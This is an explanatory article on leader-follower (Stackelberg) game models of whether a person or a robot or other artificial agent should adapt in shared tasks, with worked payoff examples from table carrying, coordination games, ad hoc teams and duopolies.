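# Leader-follower game models of whether a person or an artificial agent should adapt

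## What leading and following mean in a game between a person and an agent

A leader-follower game is a mathematical model in which one party chooses a course of action and the other adjusts to it. For example, a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room can go through the door with the robot facing it or facing away from it. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) simulates this task with a robot called HERB. HERB's sensor points forward, so the pair does better when the robot faces the door (Goal A). A newcomer does not know about the sensor and may want to turn the table the other way (Goal B). If the person and the robot turn it in different directions, the table does not move.

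So one of them has to give way, and if they are going to carry many tables together, it matters which one does. Economists developed the basic model for markets with a few large sellers, where a firm can gain by fixing its plans before its rivals fix theirs. It is also called the Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published on it in 1934. Roboticists and computer scientists have since applied it to people who work with robots, share the road with automated cars, or otherwise deal repeatedly with an artificial agent, meaning any machine or program that chooses its own actions.

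### Payoffs, policies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A higher payoff means an outcome that suits that player better. Engineers often minimise costs instead, which is equivalent. A person's payoff represents what the person wants, while a robot's payoff is whatever its designers wrote into the program. Saying that a robot "prefers" an outcome is shorthand for saying that its program assigns that outcome a higher payoff.

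A policy is a rule that maps a player's situation to an action. For a single choice, the policy is the action itself, but a longer task needs a rule that covers every step. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the robot and the person separate policies, and defines the robot's best policy as the one with the highest expected total payoff over the task, given how the person behaves. Finding that policy would be an ordinary planning problem if the robot controlled both players. Because it controls only itself, it has to estimate the person's policy from what the person does, and that policy may change in response to the robot.

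A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If a robot will only ever turn the table clockwise, the person's best response is to turn it clockwise too, because otherwise the table stays in the room. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the table task, the two obvious equilibria are both players heading for Goal A and both heading for Goal B. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players end up in. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that most real problems have several equilibria even if human and robot have identical payoffs, and that without some way of signalling, nobody can know which one the two will choose.

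The Nash definition fits players who choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game the order is explicit. The leader commits to an action, the follower observes the commitment and plays a best response, and the leader has foreseen that response when choosing. Write `u_L` and `u_F` for the two payoffs, `a` for the leader's action and `b` for the follower's:

```
follower:  b*(a) is the b that maximises u_F(a, b)
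leader:    choose the a that maximises u_L(a, b*(a))
```

The leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it is the Stackelberg equilibrium. It differs from a Nash equilibrium because the leader's payoff includes `b*(a)`, the follower's best response to `a`. A player in a Nash equilibrium treats the other's action as fixed, whereas the leader treats the follower's way of reacting as fixed and expects the follower's action to change when `a` does. The leader therefore needs a model of the follower. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) calls this model a conjecture about the follower's policy. The follower only needs to see clearly what the leader has committed to.

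### When the follower is indifferent

The formula doesn't specify which best response the follower chooses when two are equally good for the follower but very unequal for the leader. Theorists assume either that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, or against the leader, which gives a weak one. According to *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026), the strong version dominates in algorithmic game theory, partly because it is convenient to compute. When the follower is a person, the strong version assumes that person's goodwill toward the leader.

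The leader's payoff can depend heavily on what the follower does when indifferent. In a made-up example, an automated inspector commits to checking a random share of a worker's parts. Careful work is worth 1 per part to the worker. Careless work is worth 2 if the inspector skips the part and 0 if it checks. The inspector gets 4 for a careful part and 0 for a careless one, minus 1 for each check. If it checks exactly half the parts, careless work also averages 1, so the worker is indifferent. The inspector then averages 3.5 per part if the worker chooses to be careful, which is more than the 3 it would get by checking everything, but −0.5 if the worker chooses to be careless.

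If the inspector checks 51% instead, careless work averages 0.98, careful work is strictly better, and the inspector's average is 3.49, nearly as good as before. In most games, this kind of small adjustment works as far as the leader's attainable payoff is concerned. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs in general form a range, but in generic games (roughly, those without exact coincidences among the payoffs) the range shrinks to a single value.

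Bulinski and colleagues add that the commitment itself can still be fragile. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader has, with probability one, a unique best commitment, which is either a single definite action or a random mixture like the inspector's. No tie can hurt the leader if it is a single action, but if it is a mixture, the follower always has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Moving slightly away from the tie helps only against a follower who optimises exactly. At 51%, a worker who gives up 0.02 out of haste or annoyance lowers the inspector's payoff from 3.49 to −0.51. People do not optimise that precisely, so a designer has some reason to distrust any recommended commitment that relies on randomising.

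### Two small games

Two games with two choices each are enough to state most of the theory. Game A is a pure coordination game in which both players receive the same payoff, which is higher for one matching choice than for the other. Game B is a mixed-motive game in which both players want to match, but each prefers to match on its own way of doing the task.

| Outcome | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff | Total |
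|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, both choose A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Game A, both choose B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Game A, mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B, both do it the robot's way | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Game B, both do it the human's way | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Game B, mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Game A, if the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is A and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits to B, the follower's best response is B and the leader gets 3. Under the formula, the leader therefore commits to A. In both games, the follower never faces a tie when the leader commits to a definite action, because the follower has exactly one best response to each such action.

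Game A has the same structure as the table task. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their robot a positive reward at both goals, according to their relative cost, and zero everywhere else; the numbers 4 and 3 are only illustrative. But whether the task is Game A depends on whose payoffs are used. It is Game A if the payoffs measure how well the table gets through the door. A newcomer who simply wants Goal B is playing something closer to Game B, and will feel that a robot holding out for Goal A is insisting on its own way. Much of the disagreement about whether an agent should lead arises because a designer who assumes shared payoffs thinks the robot is guiding the user, while the user, going by their own payoffs, feels they are giving in.

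### Who commits and who adapts

There are three arrangements in which at least one of the two, person or agent, adapts to the other.

The agent can lead while the person adapts. In the table study, one version of HERB turned the table towards Goal A whatever the person did, so the person had only one way to finish.

The person can lead while the agent adapts. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this a leader-assistant model. They set the robot's payoff equal to the human's, but the robot does not know that payoff in advance, so most of its work is learning it. In *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025), a single parameter sets how the human and robot share the effort of avoiding each other. At 0.5 they share it fairly equally. At 0.05 the human walks straight to the target and the robot takes a long way round. In effect,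 the human leads and the robot follows, though the underlying model is not a strict Stackelberg game.

Sometimes neither side commits, and each keeps adjusting to the other, as when two pedestrians meet on a narrow pavement and twice sidestep in the same direction. The more sophisticated robot that Nikolaidis and colleagues designed also behaves this way. It starts by turning towards Goal A, estimates from the person's reactions how willing they are to switch, and adopts the person's goal if they refuse. Like a leader, it plans around how the person will respond, but it does not lead in the sense used here because it will abandon its course.

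It can also happen that both sides try to lead and neither gives way. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for two leaders explicitly: human and robot can each be a leader or a follower, and nothing guarantees that the roles fit together. In Game B, two players who each commit to their own way get 0. (A "follower" in that paper is also more timid than a Stackelberg follower. It picks the action with the best worst case over everything the leader might do, where a Stackelberg follower responds to what the leader has actually done.)

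In these models the leader is the player who does not adapt within the game. The leader need not be quicker, stronger or more active. A company may spend months fitting a robot's policy to recordings of human behaviour, but if the policy then stays fixed while the robot and a person carry the table, the robot leads. The role also doesn't depend on the kind of player. The driving controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a binary input indicating whether its own car leads. If the input is 1, the controller picks the action that works out best once the other car has responded, and if it is 0, the controller computes the other car's best commitment and returns the best response to that.

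An agent that answers every human movement within milliseconds is still a follower. Its speed makes it a more dependable one, because the person can choose each movement knowing how the agent will reply. Chasnov and colleagues saw this in a laboratory game in which a machine continually adjusted its action to lower its own cost. When the machine adapted at its slowest rate, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. At its fastest rate, play settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. A player that responds to the other can lead only by committing to a reaction rule, a fixed mapping from the other's actions to its own, which the other then has to adapt to.

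The terms "leader" and "follower" have a separate use in training language models on people's preferences, where the players in methods named after Stackelberg are usually two models rather than a person and an agent. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) have one policy answer a prompt and a second try to improve on the answer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with the language model as leader and the reward model that scores it as follower.

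### What to measure

The obvious measure of how well an arrangement works is the total payoff to both players. In Game A, the total is 8 for the better match, 6 for the worse one and 0 for a mismatch, so it distinguishes all the outcomes. In Game B, both matches total 4, so it shows only whether the players deadlocked. An experimenter who reported only team performance in Game B could not tell whether the robot or the person had always got its way.

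That is why one also needs to know which equilibrium the players reach and what the follower gets. The follower's payoff means little without a comparison, either with leading or with simultaneous play. In Game B, a person gets 1 by following and 3 by leading. Simultaneous play has no single value because the players might reach either match or a third equilibrium. In the third, each randomly chooses its own way three times out of four, they mismatch in five cases out of eight, and each averages 0.75. A person who follows the robot and gets 1 does better than that average, even though the robot gets 3.

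## Theory of commitment when both partners want the same outcome

When the leader and follower have identical payoffs, neither can gain at the other's expense. They could still miss the best outcome, but in theory either partner can secure it by visibly committing first.

### What a visible commitment achieves

Write `u(a, b)` for the payoff that both partners receive. Leader and follower now maximise the same function, so a follower who sees the commitment and knows the payoffs gives exactly the reply that the leader would have wanted:

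```
payoff to each = max over a of [ max over b of u(a, b) ]
               = max over all pairs (a, b) of u(a, b)
```

The second line is the highest payoff anywhere in the game, so the pair reaches its best joint outcome. It makes no difference who leads, because swapping the roles only changes the order of the two maximisations. A random commitment can't do better, because its payoff is an average of payoffs that are no higher than the maximum. Ties do no harm either, because when the follower is indifferent between two replies, the leader is too, so the leader doesn't need the goodwill that the automated inspector needed from its worker.

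In Game A the leader commits to A and both get 4. Simultaneous play has three equilibria. In the first, both players choose A and get 4. In the second, both choose B and get 3, and neither switches because a player who moves to A alone gets 0. In the third, each chooses A with probability 3/7, which leaves the other indifferent between A and B (4 × 3/7 = 3 × 4/7). Each then averages 12/7, or about 1.71, slightly less than the 1.75 they would average if both tossed a fair coin. Repeating the game doesn't by itself rule out the worse match, on B. If both partners play B in every round regardless of what happened before, neither gains by changing alone.

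Partners who both know the payoffs of Game A may not need a leader. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) discusses a principle under which each player does their part in the equilibrium that is best for everyone. If both partners follow it, and each is sure that the other does, they get 4 without anyone going first. A visible commitment removes the need for this mutual confidence because the follower can observe the leader's choice. The gain from commitment depends on what the partners would have done otherwise. It is 0 if both would have chosen A, 1 if they would have settled on B, and about 2.29 if they would have played the mixed equilibrium.

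The proof assumes that the follower sees the commitment and knows the payoffs. People who share a task with a robot often have to learn the payoffs as they go, and they sometimes don't see a commitment or don't believe it.

### When both partners adapt

Two adaptable partners are not always better than one, because they can fail to coordinate. Suppose the robot starts at A and the person at B, and each best-responds to the other's last move. The robot moves to B while the person moves to A. They swap back in the next round and continue this way forever, with a payoff of 0 every time.

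Two robot arms rearranging a set of objects can undo each other's work, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) call "chattering" in *Stackelberg Strategic Guidance for Heterogeneous Robots Collaboration*. Their remedy is to make one arm the leader, which plans several moves ahead using a model of how the other arm chooses. The other arm then responds to what the leader does.

Chance can also break the cycle. From a mismatch, the partners match in the next round if exactly one of them switches. If the robot switches with probability `p` and the person with probability `q`, then

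```
chance of a match in the next round = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
```

After a mismatch, the chance that the partners match in the next round is 0 if both always switch. If each switches with probability 1/2, the chance is 1/2, and a match takes two rounds on average. If each switches with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.18, and the average wait is about five and a half rounds. If one always switches and the other never does, they are certain to match in the next round, and no other combination guarantees this. So partners resolve a mismatch fastest when one leads and the other follows, even though neither gains anything from the role itself.

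The pair's payoff depends on which outcome they reach as well as how quickly they match, and the partner who holds still determines that outcome. If each switches with probability 1/2, they reach (A, A) and (B, B) equally often and earn 3.5 per round on average from then on. They earn 4 per round if the robot holds at A, but only 3 if the person holds at B, even though they match just as quickly.

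The endless swapping depends on both partners revising at the same moment. If they take turns, whoever revises first produces the match. Real people would also notice the pattern after a few rounds, but noticing it doesn't tell them who should stop switching, and if both stop, they stay mismatched. Goyal and Janssen describe this opposite failure, in which each player keeps repeating a mismatched action because each expects the other to see that switching is worthwhile. No finite run of mismatches proves that expectation wrong, because the other player could still switch in the next round.

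### Partners with nothing to tell them apart

The rule of switching with probability 1/2 is not arbitrary. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies the best way to play repeated coordination games when the players have identical preferences but don't know which of several equilibria their partner will choose. In the simplest case, all matches give the same payoff, and the players have no shared names for their actions. They only need to match, but neither can say "let's both go left" because neither knows what counts as left for the other.

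As Goyal and Janssen explain, this means that two players in indistinguishable positions have to use the same strategy and treat indistinguishable actions alike. They can't follow a plan like "you hold and I switch" because they have no way to tell which of them is "you". With two options, the best they can do is to choose each with probability 1/2 until they happen to match. That takes two rounds on average, but the number of rounds has no upper limit.

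The problem is easier with three options than with two. Each player first picks one of the three at random, and they match with probability 1/3. If they don't match, exactly one option remains that neither picked, and both choose it in the second round. They never need more than two rounds, and the average is 5/3. With two options, a mismatch means that each option has been picked once, so neither stands out.

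In Game A, the payoffs already make A stand out. In many everyday conventions, such as which side to pass on or which of two identical boxes to lift first, the payoffs don't make either option stand out. A person and a robot have an advantage over two strangers in these cases because they are easy to tell apart. A designer can program the robot always to hold its course or always to yield, so the pair can follow the plan "one holds and the other switches." This works only if the person knows which behavior the designer chose. If the robot always yields and the person yields too, they will keep swapping sides in the doorway.

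There is more disagreement about what happens after the first match. Haller and Crawford have players stay coordinated by using precedent as a focal point, a solution that stands out to both of them. Goyal and Janssen reply that individual rationality doesn't justify this in the two-option game. After a match, repeating the same action is an optimal plan, but so is alternating between the two options in step, and neither player can tell from the match which plan the other has in mind. They conclude that rational players can learn a new convention only if some convention already exists.

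This seems right as a point about rationality, but it is probably a minor worry between two people, since most people would take repetition for granted. It matters more with a machine, because a person can't be sure what assumptions are built into its program.

People may also fail to find the optimal strategies. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited the mental demands on the players and the information they received. Irrelevant information or a more complicated task could interfere, and players didn't always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one. A designer probably can't rely on people discovering the three-option trick for themselves.

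### Who should lead when one partner knows more

Who leads makes a difference when one partner has private information, but not when both partners know everything that matters. Suppose there are two targets, each equally likely to be the right one, and only the person knows which it is. The pair gets 1 if both go to the right target and 0 otherwise.

If the person leads, the person goes to the right target, the robot follows, and they get a payoff of 1. If the robot leads, it has to guess. Half the time it commits to the wrong target and the person can't make up for it, so their average payoff is 1/2. Simultaneous play also gives 1/2, because the robot still has to guess.

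The robot needs less knowledge here than the proof assumed. It only has to know that the person knows the right target and that matching is rewarded, because it can learn the target from the person's action when the person leads. If the robot had a clue that was right 80% of the time, having it lead would be worth 0.8, which is better than guessing but worse than following someone who knows the target.

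In the table task, the robot has the better claim to lead if the missing fact is the direction of HERB's sensor, and the person has the better claim if the missing fact is where the person wants the table to go.

Information may also be divided between the partners. Suppose the person knows which target is right, the robot knows which of two corridors is open, and the pair needs both facts to succeed. The pair averages 1/2 if either partner commits to the entire plan, but gets 1 if the person commits to the target and the robot to the corridor. So when a task contains several decisions, the partner who should lead may differ from one decision to the next.

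Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a more general model of the case in which only the person knows the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. In the cooperative version, the robot starts with a range of possible goals and narrows it down by watching the person. Both receive the person's payoff, so the person has a reason to act in a way that makes the goal clear.

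When both partners want the same outcome, the leader may do better by acting differently from how they would act alone. Suppose a person and a robot have to meet at one of two shelves to lift a crate together, and only the person knows which shelf. If the person walks straight there, the walk takes 10 seconds, but for the first 6 seconds it looks the same as a walk to the other shelf. The robot needs 8 seconds once it knows where to go, so they can lift the crate after 14 seconds. If the person veers towards the shelf immediately, the walk takes 11 seconds, but the robot knows where to go after 2 seconds and arrives after 10. They can then lift the crate after 11 seconds, which is 3 seconds sooner.

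Besides knowing the goal, a leader has to predict the follower's replies, sometimes over many steps. Zhao, Shi and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Learning for Collaborative Assembly Task Planning*, suggest that when two robots assemble a product, the more advanced one can lead. That is reasonable when designers have given both robots their goals. When a person works with a robot, the robot may be able to compute more moves ahead while the person knows what the job is for, so the two criteria can favor different leaders.

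### The cost of a leader who ignores news

A leader may know more than the followers at the start but not later. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, model this problem for a large organisation. The leader announces an initial estimate of the best direction. Each follower gets some private information and acts. The leader then gets further information and fixes the final direction. The organisation loses when followers' actions differ from one another, when they differ from the final direction, and when the final direction doesn't suit the circumstances.

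The followers know the leader may revise the plan, so they try to guess the revision. Their actions differ because each has different information, and they differ less when the leader revises less. Bolton and colleagues call a leader resolute if he overrates the precision of his first estimate and therefore gives later information too little weight. They prove that some resoluteness helps the organisation but too much hurts it.

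The benefit and the cost can be of very different sizes. Take the case where the leader's first estimate, the later news and each follower's information are all equally precise, with an error variance of 1. From the formulas in the paper, one can work out the expected loss:

| Leader | Expected loss, many followers | Expected loss, one follower |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs all information correctly | 0.735 | 0.714 |
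| Overrates the first estimate's precision by 12.5% | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| Never revises | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With many followers, 12.5% is the best degree of resoluteness, and it improves the result by about 0.2%. Never revising makes it 36% worse.

Even the small gain disappears for a pair with identical payoffs. The gain exists because followers in the model undervalue coordination. Everybody benefits when the followers act alike, but each of them is too small to affect this and so ignores it. The last column omits the penalty for differences among followers, which a single follower cannot incur, and the leader who weighs all the information correctly then does best. So in this model, when one person and one robot want the same thing, the leader gains nothing by being more stubborn than the evidence warrants. Commitment can still be useful, because a robot can commit to a policy that already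 specifies how it will react to news.

Bolton and colleagues also consider a leader whose later information comes from watching the followers. This version has two stable equilibria. In one, the followers expect the leader to pay attention, so they act partly on their own information, and the leader learns from their actions. In the other, which Bolton and colleagues call dictatorial, the followers expect the leader to ignore them, so they copy the announcement, and the leader is right to ignore them because their actions contain no information.

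The informative equilibrium can be hard to sustain. When the leader is unbiased and the leader's first estimate is as precise as each follower's information, the equilibrium exists only if the noise in what the leader observes has at most 1/48 the variance of the leader's initial error. The condition is stricter for a more resolute leader.

The model is about companies, but the dictatorial equilibrium has a counterpart in the table task. If the robot never yields when the person pushes the other way, the person has no reason to keep pushing. The robot's records will then show a cooperative partner, even if the person knows of an obstacle the robot has missed.

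### Moving a partner to a better convention

So far the leader has committed before the pair had any habits, but often the partners already have a convention that works, and one of them knows of a better one. Suppose that in Game A they have been matching on B and the person best-responds to the robot's last move. If the robot switches to A, they get 0 in that round and 4 in each later round, whereas staying at B gives them 3 in every round. Switching puts them ahead only from the fifth round, so they gain nothing from it if they will play only four rounds.

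With more than two actions, the leader also has to choose a route. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, study an agent that works with an unfamiliar teammate and can't communicate with it except by acting. Both receive the same payoff. The teammate may not know the agent's payoffs, or may not trust it to do its part in the best joint action, so it simply best-responds to what the agent did last. Their main example has these payoffs:

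| Agent's action | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 | Teammate plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts at 25, and the agent aims for 40. If it jumps straight to row 3 while the teammate is still playing 1, they get 0. The teammate then responds by playing 3, and they get 40 from then on. Compared with getting 40 from the start, the pair loses a total of 40 by making this jump.

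The agent can also go through row 2. The pair then gets 10 in the first round, which is 30 short of the best payoff. In the second round, the teammate responds to row 2 by playing column 2 while the agent moves to row 3, and they get 33, which is 7 short. After that they get 40 each round. This route takes one round longer to reach the best payoff than going straight to row 3, but its total shortfall is 37 rather than 40. (Stone and colleagues give the totals as 52 and 55 because they also count the 15 that the pair forgoes in the starting round.) By the third round, the pair has earned more in total by either route than by staying at 25.

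The comparison changes if the teammate remembers the agent's last three moves and best-responds to how often each action occurred. After one move to row 3, two of the three remembered moves are still row 1, so the teammate stays where it is. An agent that jumps straight to row 3 therefore receives 0 twice and gives up 80 in payoff. Going through row 2 now takes two rounds at 10 and three at 33, which gives up 81, so jumping is slightly better. (The paper prints 106 for the slower route, but its own method gives 96, including the starting round; the ranking is the same either way.) More importantly, the agent now has to give up at least 80 to lead the teammate, instead of 37. The increase comes from the teammate's caution in adapting, even though the teammate would prefer the new outcome too.

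Detours can also be best in other games, more often when each player has more actions. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables of each of several sizes and looked for starting points from which an indirect route was best, given a teammate that remembers one move. They found such a starting point in 44 of the tables with three actions per player and in 928 of those with ten. Their algorithm finds the best routes quickly for this kind of teammate, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the teammate's memory.

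They also allow for a teammate that sometimes acts at random, in which case the agent should consider all the payoffs its action might produce. In a made-up example, one action yields 100 if the teammate replies correctly and 0 if it doesn't, while another yields 90 or 80, respectively. If the teammate picks one of its two replies at random 40% of the time and otherwise replies correctly, it is correct 80% of the time overall. The first action then averages 80 and the second 88, so the leader should choose the second, even though its best payoff is lower.

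These calculations all assume that the agent knows exactly how its teammate reacts. A robot does not know in advance how much a person remembers or how randomly they act, and if it misjudges this, it may abandon the move to row 3 after one bad round, just before it would have worked. Stone and colleagues also leave open what happens when the teammate is trying to steer the agent at the same time.

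Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that an agent with several teammates may be unable to lead them to the best joint action, and should then aim for the best repeating cycle of joint actions it can reach.

A leader's commitment can fail when there are two followers, even if all three partners want the same outcome. Suppose each partner gets 4 if all choose B, 2 if all choose A, 1 if exactly two choose A, and 0 if only one does. They start at A, and the leader switches to B. With the other follower still at A, each follower gets 1 by staying and 0 by joining the leader, so both stay. However long the leader holds out at B, all three keep getting 1, although they would all rather be at B together.

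## Theory of who gains when the partners' interests differ

When the partners' payoffs differ, a commitment affects both the size of the benefits and how they divide them. In Game B, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1, so choosing a leader only decides who gets the larger share.

Whether the person is worse off by following depends on what would have happened otherwise. Following is the worse role, but it still gives the person more than the mixed equilibrium, which averages 0.75. If the two would otherwise have taken turns, each would have averaged 2, and the person loses half of that by following. A designer could therefore correctly report that both partners gained from the robot leading, if the comparison is with an uncoordinated pair, or that the person lost, if the comparison is with turn-taking.

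### What a leader gains by committing to a mixture

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in two-player games, a leader who can commit to a random mixture of actions doesn't have to do worse than in simultaneous play. The leader can commit to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response, so if the follower plays it, the leader gets the Nash payoff. Some other commitment may give the leader a higher payoff. If the follower is indifferent, the leader can usually adjust its commitment slightly to break the tie in its own favor, as the automated inspector did.

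The guarantee depends on the leader being able to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who has to commit to one action always loses, but one who commits to playing each action with probability one third breaks even on average, as in simultaneous play.

The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only their own part, and neither gains by disobeying. In Game B, tossing a coin to decide whose way to use is a correlated equilibrium in which each partner averages 2. A leader can always do at least as well as in a correlated equilibrium. Suppose we group the mediator's draws by the instruction the follower receives. The leader's payoff is an average over these groups, so in at least one group the leader gets that average or more. The leader can commit to the mixture of its own actions that occurs in that group,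 and the follower's instruction is still a best response to it. In the coin-toss example, the robot commits to its own way and gets 3 instead of 2, while the person gets 1 instead of 2.

According to von Stengel and Zamir, most of the conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. After the leader commits, the followers still play a game among themselves, which can have several equilibria. Theorems about leading one person therefore don't necessarily apply to a robot that leads a team.

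### A leader that profits from being hard to predict

The next game is in the style of Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), which is about how a leader can calculate its best commitment. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from playing Up than Down, whatever the follower does, and 2 more when the follower plays Right rather than Left. The follower does better playing Left against Up and Right against Down. In simultaneous play, the leader plays Up, the follower expects this and plays Left, and the payoffs are (2, 1), with the leader's listed first. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the payoffs are (3, 1), so the leader gets the whole increase in the total.

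The leader can do better still by mixing. If it plays Up with probability `p`, the follower expects `p` from Left and `1 − p` from Right. To find the best mixture, the leader considers each reply in turn:

```
to get Left:   p must be at least 1/2; leader gets 1 + p, at most 2
to get Right:  p must be at most 1/2;  leader gets 3 + p, at most 3.5
```

So the best commitment is an even mixture, with payoffs of (3.5, 0.5) if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. If the follower plays Left instead, the leader gets only 1.5. The leader can avoid the tie by playing Up 49% of the time and still get 3.49. In larger games, each line of this calculation becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A leader who knows both players' payoffs can therefore usually compute its best commitment against a single follower.

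The optimal mixture halves the follower's payoff. While the follower plays Right, the leader gets `3 + p` and the follower `1 − p`, so the total stays at 4 and raising `p` only moves payoff from one to the other. The follower's payoff is the probability of matching the leader's action correctly, and the even mixture makes this as low as possible. One attraction of a robot that leads is that people can see what it will do and plan around it. In this game, the robot's designers could raise its payoff by taking that away. (The calculation also assumes that the follower accepts 0.5 without complaint, whereas people in laboratory games sometimes give up payoff to punish a leader.)

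Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure how much a leader gains from committing to a single action and to a mixture of actions. If the leader commits to Down, it gets 1.5 times its Nash payoff and the follower's payoff stays at its Nash level. If the leader commits to the even mixture, it gets 1.75 times its Nash payoff and the follower gets half of its own.

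*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in two-player games without degenerate ties, if the leader's best commitment is a definite action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader would prefer another action against the same reply, and could gain by mixing in a little of that action without changing the reply. Here, Down and Right are not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would rather play Up against Right, so its best commitment mixes in some Up. In Game B, the robot's way is already a Nash equilibrium, and mixing doesn't help. A leader whose best commitment is a definite action therefore only selects among outcomes that simultaneous play could also produce, while a leader that randomises may reach new ones.

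### Two markets with opposite results for the follower

Followers can also gain from a leader who cares only about its own payoff. The standard examples are duopolies, which are markets with two sellers.

Suppose first that two firms make the same product at no cost and choose quantities `q1` and `q2`. The price is `12 − q1 − q2`, and firm 2's best response is `(12 − q1)/2`. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If firm 1 leads, it foresees firm 2's response and maximises its own profit, `q1(12 − q1)/2`. It makes 6, the follower cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

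Now suppose the firms set prices for similar but not identical products, and firm `i` sells `12 − 2p_i + p_j`. Its best response is to charge `(12 + p_j)/4`. In simultaneous play, both charge 4, sell 8 and earn 32. A leader charges about 4.29 because it foresees that the follower will respond by raising its own price to about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2. Both earn more than in simultaneous play, but the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader.

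*Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) explains why identical firms that compete on price would rather follow than lead. If the follower copied the leader's price of 4.29, each would earn about 33.06. Undercutting the leader raises the follower's profit to 33.15 and lowers the leader's to 32.14. The leader still earns more than the 32 it would have earned in simultaneous play, because it could have secured that 32 by charging 4.

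### Why the slope of the best response matters

Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) attributes the difference between the two markets to the slope of the follower's best response. This response slopes down in the quantity game, where the follower makes less when the leader makes more, and up in the price game, where the follower charges more when the leader does.

Suppose the leader moves slightly away from the simultaneous equilibrium. Its action there was already a best response, so a small change has almost no direct effect on its own payoff. The follower's adjustment has almost no effect on the follower's payoff for the same reason. What remains is how each player's action affects the other:

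```
change in leader's payoff   ≈ (effect of b on u_L) × (slope of b*) × (change in a)
change in follower's payoff ≈ (effect of a on u_F) × (change in a)
```

In the quantity game, each firm loses when the other produces more. The leader produces more to get the follower to produce less, and the leader's increase hurts the follower. In the price game, each firm gains when the other charges more. The leader raises its price to get the follower to charge more, and the leader's increase helps the follower. If the leader raises its price from 4 to 4.1, it gains about 0.08 and the follower gains about 0.40.

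When the players' actions help each other, or hurt each other, the follower gains if its best-response curve slopes upward and loses if it slopes downward. When one player's action helps and the other's hurts, the reverse is true.

The same reasoning applies to shared work. Suppose a person and a robot each choose how much effort to put into a job from which both benefit, and write `x` for a player's own effort and `y` for the partner's. Two made-up payoff formulas represent different kinds of job:

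```
efforts replace each other:   6(x + y) − (x + y)²/2 − x²/2
efforts enhance each other:   3(x + y) + xy/2 − x²
```

| Game | Each, simultaneous play | Leader | Follower | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 | −5 |
| Prices | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 | +1.3 |
| Efforts replace each other | 14 | 14.4 | 12.2 | −1.4 |
| Efforts enhance each other | 10 | 10.3 | 12.3 | +2.6 |

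Both jobs have an equilibrium in which each partner contributes 2 units of effort. When efforts replace each other, the leader commits to only 1.2 units, and the follower makes up part of the difference by contributing 2.4. A robot whose payoff falls with its own battery use or wear could lead in this way, leaving work for the person. When efforts enhance each other, the leader commits to about 2.6 units and the follower responds with about 2.1. A person would have good reason to welcome a robot leader when efforts enhance each other and to resent one when they replace each other, even though the robot is only maximising its own payoff in both cases.

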